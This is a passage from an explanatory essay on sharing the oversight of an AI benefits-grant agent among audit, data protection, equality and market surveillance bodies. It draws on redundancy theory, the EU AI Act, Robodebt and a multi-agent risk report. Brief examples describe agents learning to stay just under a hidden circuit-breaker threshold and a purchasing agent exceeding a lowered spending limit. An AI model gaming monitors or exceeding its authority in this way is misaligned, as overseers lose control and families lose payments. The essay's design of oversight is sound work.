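Reopening a case does not compensate a family that has already lost its flat. The agency should pay the grants first and handle the larger claims for compensation in a separate procedure, so that 3,000 simple payments do not wait for a few dozen difficult assessments. It could ask the builder to cover the compensation and the cost of the search, but not the €1.8 million in grants, which the agency already owed the families.

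If the agent had instead paid €600 each to 3,000 families who did not qualify, the €1.8 million would be a real loss. The agency would do better to claim it from the builder, if its contract allows this, than to demand the money back from the families. At an hour per case, recovering it from the families would occupy the agency's ten reviewers for about 43 working days, and German law usually lets people keep a benefit they received and spent in good faith.

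## Can several bodies share the oversight?

If only the benefits agency oversees its agent, a fault can last as long as the agency overlooks it or finds it convenient. Robodebt's income averaging lasted more than four years this way. In shared oversight, which scholars call polycentric, several bodies, each with its own powers, oversee the same system. Together they can catch more unlawful acts than a single overseer, but under some conditions they catch fewer.

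### Why cities have many governments

In the 1950s many American reformers wanted to merge the dozens of municipalities and special districts around each large city into one government. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren defended keeping them separate in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). A playground, a police patrol and a water supply serve areas of very different sizes, so no single boundary suits them all. The three argued that formally independent authorities can work as one system if they take account of each other, make contracts and have somewhere to settle disputes. Research is needed to find out whether the authorities in a particular area do so.

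Elinor Ostrom did some of that research and described it in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010). In the metropolitan areas she studied, small and medium-sized police departments did at least as well as large ones at patrolling neighbourhoods, while crime laboratories benefited from being larger. Overseeing an AI agent probably also includes some tasks that suit small bodies and others that suit large ones. For example, a local caseworker can best judge whether a family is in serious need, but a national laboratory is better placed to test a language model.

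Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite experiments in which Chilean fishers often formed one large group when monitoring was cheap and many smaller groups when there was no monitoring. People may accept a single authority more readily if they can monitor it.

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) claims two advantages for many-centred governance of AI. Several jurisdictions can try different rules and learn sooner what works locally, and anyone trying to manipulate the system has to win over several bodies with the power to refuse. The paper proposes these claims as a research agenda and has not tested them. The second is plausible in a case like Albania's, where prosecutors suspect the leaders of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders. If an outside body held its own copy of the bids, a corrupt official would have to tamper with both copies.

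### Three overseers and one log

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He opens with a flight that developed a rudder problem, but the pilot could still land because other features of the aircraft compensated. Landau thought government needed spare parts as well. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors.

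Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* points out that spare parts help most if they fail independently. If an audit office, a data protection authority and an ombudsman each catch 70% of an agent's violations, and their misses are unrelated, all three would be expected to miss the same violation 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 97.3%.

Now suppose all three work from the same log, and it omits a fifth of the violations. They still catch 97.3% of the violations in the log but none of the others. If *n* overseers each catch a share *c* of the violations they can see, and the log contains a share *k* of all violations, together they catch

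*k* × (1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*n*</sup>).

The overseers may also relax because they know that others are watching. The table assumes that in this case each catches only 30%.

| Arrangement | Violations caught | Missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer at 70%, complete log | 70% | 300 |
| Three at 70% each, complete log | 97.3% | 27 |
| Three at 70% each, log omits a fifth | 77.8% | 222 |
| Three at 30% each, complete log | 65.7% | 343 |
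| Three at 30% each, log omits a fifth | 52.6% | 474 |

The incomplete log is a common-cause failure, a single fault that weakens several safeguards at once. A fourth overseer would raise the share of violations caught from 77.8% to only 79.4%, and no number of overseers could raise it above 80%. If the agency instead filled three quarters of the gaps in the log, the original three would catch 92.4%. A shared blind spot has a similar effect. If all three overseers use the same model to search for violations and it always misses the same 30%, they catch no more together than one would alone.

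The three relaxed overseers together catch less than one diligent overseer, as happens whenever each catches less than about 33%. The 30% in the table is an assumption, but there are good reasons to expect some relaxation. Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) uses game theory to model a politician who assigns the same task to several agencies, which have their own policy preferences and choose how hard to work. Duplication can help the politician if the agencies' aims differ from hers, but it helps less if even one of them largely shares her aims. Several agencies can also achieve less than one, because each leaves the effort to the others. If she can take the task away from an agency, she may not need duplication.

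For oversight, this suggests that a parliament should first look for one body that wants to find the agent's errors. It should add others mainly if it doubts that body's motives, for example because the same minister sets the body's budget and the agency's savings target.

Scott Sagan raised the same worry about guarding nuclear sites. He described three ways in which extra guards could make a site less safe: one fault can disable several guards, guards can leave the work to each other, and managers who feel protected can take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three. But a simulation can only show that such effects are possible under its assumptions. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replies that Sagan's arguments call for careful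 thought about the number of guards but do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more.

Overlapping oversight also increases false alarms. Suppose again that 25 of 5,000 grant payments in a day are unlawful. Three overseers each run a monitor that catches 70% of the unlawful payments and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones, and the monitors' errors are independent.

| Who can hold a payment | Unlawful payments held, of 25 | Lawful payments held, of 4,975 |
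|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 17 or 18 | About 100 |
| Any one of three | 24 | About 293 |
| Any two of three, if they agree | 19 or 20 | About 6 |

If each overseer can stop a payment alone, almost 300 families a day would wait for money they are entitled to. Requiring two overseers to agree before stopping a payment would catch slightly more unlawful payments than a single overseer does, with far fewer false alarms. The advantage shrinks if the overseers tend to misread the same documents.

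### Who can see, judge, stop and correct

Most existing arrangements developed without anyone doing this arithmetic. Doran blames much of the duplication in the US government on congressional committees with overlapping jurisdictions, each of which protects its own programmes. For example, more than a dozen federal agencies share responsibility for food safety. Such overlap may still improve reliability, but nobody designed the agencies to fail independently.

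The EU's AI Act divides oversight more deliberately. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates the model and the system separately. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. The national market surveillance authority supervises most systems built on them, including the grant agent. If an EU institution uses the system, the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises it instead.

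Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as a national equality body, obtain the documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems if they need them for their work. If the documents do not settle whether someone has violated fundamental rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system. The power to obtain documents will probably matter little for benefits systems until December 2027, when the duties to produce most of them start to apply.

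| Body | What it can see | What it judges | Can it stop the agent? | Can it get a refused family its grant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance authority | Technical documents, data and, under conditions, source code | Compliance with the AI Act | Yes, it can order changes or withdrawal | No |
| EU AI Office | Documents on the model, and the model itself | The model provider's duties | It can have a model restricted or withdrawn | No |
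| Data protection authority | Personal data and how the agency uses them | Compliance with the GDPR | Yes, it can ban the use of the data | No, though it can order the agency to correct false data |
| Body under Article 77 | Documents kept under the AI Act | Fundamental rights, within its mandate | Not under the Act | Depends on national law |
| US inspector general | The department's records | Waste, fraud and abuse | No | No, only recommend it |
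| US Government Accountability Office | Records of federal programmes | Performance, spending and bid protests | No, but a bid protest usually delays a contract | No, only recommend it |
| US federal court | Mainly the record the agency compiled | Legality | Yes, if someone sues | It can overturn the refusal |

Suppose the grant agent refuses foreign nationals more often because it misreads their documents. The equality body could obtain the test results and ask for new tests, the data protection authority could examine how the agent uses nationality data, and the market surveillance authority could order a repair. But none of them could make the agency reopen the refusals.

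The Act also leaves a gap in the oversight of companies that supply the tools an agent uses. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these companies are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. If an online address register returns wrong results, the market surveillance authority can hold the system's provider responsible for relying on it, but the register's owner may have no duties under the Act. The AI Office may draft voluntary contract terms for such suppliers, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these will produce enough technical cooperation.

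The United Kingdom coordinates existing regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The competition, data protection and communications regulators set it up in 2020, and the financial regulator joined in 2021. In a one-year trial from April 2024, companies could ask a question about a new product and get a joint answer from the regulators concerned. In October 2025 the forum asked businesses how existing rules affect agentic AI. The forum has no legal powers, so only its member regulators can issue orders.

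This helps a company that wants to sell a shopping agent, but it would do less for people who apply for benefits. Of the forum's four members, only the data protection regulator would normally have much to do with a benefits decision. The equality regulator, the parliamentary ombudsman and the National Audit Office might notice unlawful refusals, but they are not members.

In the United States, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) have broad access to information but little power to order changes. An inspector general is a watchdog inside a federal department who can examine its records and reports to both Congress and the head of the department. The GAO audits federal programmes for Congress. A court can stop an unlawful programme, but only if somebody sues, and a family that does not know why an agency refused its application has little reason to sue. If an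 AI agent helped to award a contract, a losing bidder would be in a stronger position, because a timely protest to the GAO normally suspends the award or the work while the GAO considers it.

Two overseers with similar tasks are more useful when different people can dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The president cannot dismiss the head of the GAO, because the law leaves removal to Congress.

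### A ban in Finland and a gap in Australia

A Finnish case shows how bodies with different powers can complement each other. In 2015 a credit company refused to let a man buy building materials on credit. Its scoring system used statistics about groups defined by traits including sex, native language, age and place of residence. The company would have given him credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The country's non-discrimination ombudsman investigated his complaint but could not ban the method herself, so she took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In March 2018 the tribunal banned the method and threatened a fine of €100,000 if the company continued to use it.

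The man did not have to pay for a lawsuit or prove how the scoring worked, and the ban protected later applicants who had never complained. But the case took more than two years, and the tribunal had no power to award him compensation. The system was also fairly simple to investigate because the company could list the characteristics it scored. Such a list would be harder to produce for an agent that decides in each case what to read.

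Oversight of the Robodebt scheme failed although several bodies each had some of the necessary powers. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could cancel only the debt of the person who had appealed, the Commonwealth Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme but only recommend changes, and the department could have stopped income averaging but did not.

Australia's oversight bodies lacked a link, because the tribunal had no duty to report a repeated error to anyone who could stop it. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled against averaging in March 2017, while the Ombudsman was investigating. The department did not appeal, so the case did not go to the tribunal's upper level, which published its rulings. In Finland, the ombudsman could take her findings to a body that could impose a general ban.

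### When the agent deals with other organisations' agents

An agent may also deal with agents that belong to somebody else, and then no organisation sees the whole transaction. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report prepared for the Australian government, distinguish three settings by the rules that all the agents have in common:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent.
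- **Federated governance:** several organisations run their own agents under an agreed set of rules.
- **Open environments:** agents deal with strangers, and no authority governs them all.

An institution can easily misjudge which setting it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that a service designed for human customers is no longer under singular governance as soon as a customer uses her own agent. For the benefits agency, this would happen when an applicant's AI assistant answers the agency's question about a missing payslip.

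Suppose the agency and several payroll companies agree to let their agents exchange data. The grant agent asks for an applicant's "income", meaning last month's wage, and the payroll agent returns the total since January. Both agents use the agreed message format but interpret "income" differently, which Reid and colleagues call semantic divergence. They recommend that participants define important terms in their agreement and test their agents together, because no participant can realistically simulate the others' agents.

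If the mistake leads to a refusal, each organisation's log shows its own agent working as intended. An investigator has to join the two logs, which may be impossible if they identify the request or the agents differently. Reid and colleagues therefore propose an identity system that links each agent to a responsible organisation, a shared log that reveals tampering, and signed records in which each organisation vouches for what its own agents did. A signature does not prove that a record is true, but a payroll company that has signed "income: €14,000" cannot later claim to have sent €2,000.

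When an organization changes its agent's authority, the change also has to take effect in systems that other bodies run. In one of the report's examples, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The company cannot cancel the purchase alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute procedure. Checking the limit again just before the deal would have prevented this, and a clearance period (a delay before the deal takes effect) would have given the company time to withdraw.

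For fast-moving failures, Reid and colleagues recommend circuit breakers, which automatically slow or pause the agents when some measure crosses a threshold. When the breakers protect a shared resource, Reid and colleagues want to hide the threshold from participants so that agents cannot learn to stay just below it. A public body would find this secrecy difficult, since a family whose payment is on hold is entitled to reasons. The body could tell an outside overseer the threshold in advance and tell the family afterwards which rule held up its money.

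Some violations are visible only to a body that sees many organisations. Suppliers' pricing agents might learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable and settle on high prices without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, which found that in markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36% after the competitors adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but the same could happen with agents that bid for public contracts. One ministry would see only a few expensive bids, but a competition authority with data from 200 tenders could notice that prices move together.

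In an open environment, nobody can order all the agents to stop, and counting them is difficult. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners. One person sending complaints through 1,000 agents could easily mislead an ombudsman who ranks problems by the number of complaints. Reid and colleagues say that an institution whose agent operates in an open environment can either restrict it to a narrow task with few tools or let it rely on voluntary standards and public infrastructure for checking strangers' identities and reputations. They describe that infrastructure as largely immature, so a benefits agency should choose the narrow task. Its agent can treat whatever an applicant's assistant sends as a statement by the applicant that still needs checking.

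The report is an analytical framework and does not test how well its controls work. Few of its examples have agents on both sides of a transaction. Walmart, for instance, uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers still negotiate through people.

### Democratic control of the agents' rules

Many of these controls are themselves software, which worries Almeida and colleagues. They regard an algorithm as an institution when it sets rules for how people interact and who gets what. By this definition, an AI agent is both an institution and an actor within it. The grant agent, for example, can develop a working standard for "serious need" and apply it to a family in the same step. The usual proposals for controlling agents, such as automated registration and licensing, add more algorithmic institutions, and each leaves people with fewer decisions to make.

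Almeida and colleagues propose instead to make these institutions democratic. They want people to lead the audits, and to define and record an agent's objectives so that responsibility for its acts can still be traced to someone. They prefer many small, documented trials, in which the people concerned help design the system, to large councils of stakeholder representatives. They cite GovAI, an Australian government platform where public servants develop and test AI tools.

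The proposal leaves out much that an institution would need to know, including who may take part, how they decide and whether they can stop an agent. Its two main claims are also hard to reconcile, because if manual checks are too slow for machine decisions, as Almeida and colleagues believe, audits led by people cannot cover every decision either. The claims are compatible only if people set the rules and examine samples, while software applies the rules to each case. Almeida and colleagues accept automated systems that improve accountability, but object to layers of controllers that exclude people.

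The benefits agency could try this with a paid panel of 24 people, half of them former applicants and the rest caseworkers, tenants' advisers and landlords. Once a year, the panel would read 60 anonymised decisions and propose changes to the agent's written instructions, such as counting money owed to relatives the same way as rent arrears. The agency would have to accept or reject each proposal publicly and give its reasons. It could not promise to obey the panel, because the law gives the discretion to the agency's officials.

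Such a panel might notice that the agency is using the wrong test of need, which an auditor who checks decisions against the instructions would miss. But the panel would be too slow to catch a sudden fault. Members who have received grants may also judge differently from people whose applications failed, so the agency should include some rejected applicants on the panel.

### One lead regulator, divided tasks or overlapping powers

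The simplest arrangement is a single regulator that sees the log, judges the agent and can stop it. Herman Finer made the general case for clear lines of command in 1941, arguing that democratic ministerial responsibility depends on them. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* describes his dispute with Carl Friedrich as a founding debate about responsibility in government. With a single regulator, everyone knows whom to blame, and the regulator cannot assume that another body will act. But if it misses a fault or gives in to political pressure, nobody else can step in.

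When several bodies divide the oversight by task, each checks what it knows best. A data protection authority examines the use of personal data, an equality body looks for discrimination and an audit office checks spending. The risk is that a fault may fit none of their mandates. When the agent mistook one supermarket chain's cumulative pay for monthly wages, it wrongly refused 3,000 families regardless of nationality. An equality body might have found no pattern, and an audit office concerned with overspending would have seen €1.8 million less spent. The data protection authority could have treated the wages as inaccurate data, but only if someone had told it about them.

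Bodies with overlapping powers can each examine the same decision and act on it. This arrangement is the most likely to detect problems if the bodies use different information, but it also causes the most confusion if they issue contradictory orders.

| Model | Share of violations caught | Who must act on a fault | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lead regulator | 70% | The regulator | Nobody corrects its mistakes |
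| Divided tasks | 63% | Whichever body has the mandate | A fault belongs to nobody |
| Overlapping powers | 97.3% if independent, 65.7% if each relaxes to 30% | Unclear unless the law names someone | Bodies wait for each other |

The figures are based on the assumptions that each body catches 70% of the violations in what it examines and that, when tasks are divided, one violation in ten falls outside every body's mandate. They somewhat overstate the advantage of overlapping powers, because three bodies that all examine everything cost about three times as much as one. A single regulator with the same total budget could hire more reviewers and would probably catch more than 70%, but it would still have one director and one interpretation of the law.

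An institution can let several bodies look for faults in an agent's decisions but name one or two that must act on them. Letting more bodies see and judge the decisions adds chances to discover a fault without burdening applicants, but giving more of them the power to stop payments leaves more families waiting.

### Oversight of the grant agency

The benefits agency could divide the four powers like this:

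| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| See | The outside checker writes the log. The national audit office keeps a complete copy that the agency cannot change. The data protection authority, equality body and ombudsman can read the parts they need. |
| Judge | Each body applies its own law, and any of them can declare a suspected fault. |
| Stop | A named duty officer at the agency and the market surveillance authority can each halt refusals, payments or both. |
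| Correct | The agency must search for and reopen similar cases. The ombudsman checks a sample, and a court settles disputes. |

The audit office holds the log because it is independent of the agency and has reason to compare records with bank statements. It should not be able to halt payments, since it would later have to audit the effects of its own orders. The duty officer can act within minutes but may be under pressure to keep the agent running, so the market surveillance authority also needs the power to order a halt. The AI Act already lets it order a provider or deployer to correct or withdraw a non-compliant system, but a legislature would probably have to add the power to impose an immediate temporary halt.

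A halt on refusals can last until someone has found the fault, because it delays only about 1,000 letters a day. A halt on payments leaves about 4,000 families a day without money, so it should end after one working day unless the market surveillance authority confirms it in writing. Without a time limit, an overseer that fears blame for a wrong payment could keep thousands of families waiting and face no consequences itself. During a payment halt, caseworkers should be able to pay an advance to anyone facing eviction or without heating.

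To avoid repeating Robodebt, where rulings against the scheme went unpublished, any oversight body that finds a fault would have one working day to tell the others, and courts would send every judgment against the agent to all of the bodies. The market surveillance authority would then be responsible for following up the fault unless another body accepted that responsibility in writing.

The overseers should also get some of their information from outside the log, because a decision missing from the log may still show up elsewhere. The audit office has bank statements, the ombudsman hears complaints from applicants, and the equality body can send test applications from invented people if the law allows it.

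Parliament can test whether three overseers are really independent by having an outside team plant the same 100 errors in the files each one examines. If each catches 70 and their misses are unrelated, about three errors should escape all of them. If 20 do, the overseers tend to miss the same errors, and a fourth using the same methods would add little. The test would also show whether one of them has begun to rely on the others. Each body should learn its own results first, and the others' only after it has explained the errors it missed.

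This arrangement makes sense for 5,000 decisions a day. A town that pays 30 hardship grants a month could have a caseworker read every file, so it would not need five outside bodies to watch its agent. It would still need someone to test the model and keep the log, which it could hardly do well alone. Fifty towns could share one testing centre and one log service, as police departments shared crime laboratories in Ostrom's research. Each town's caseworkers would keep the power to halt its payments.
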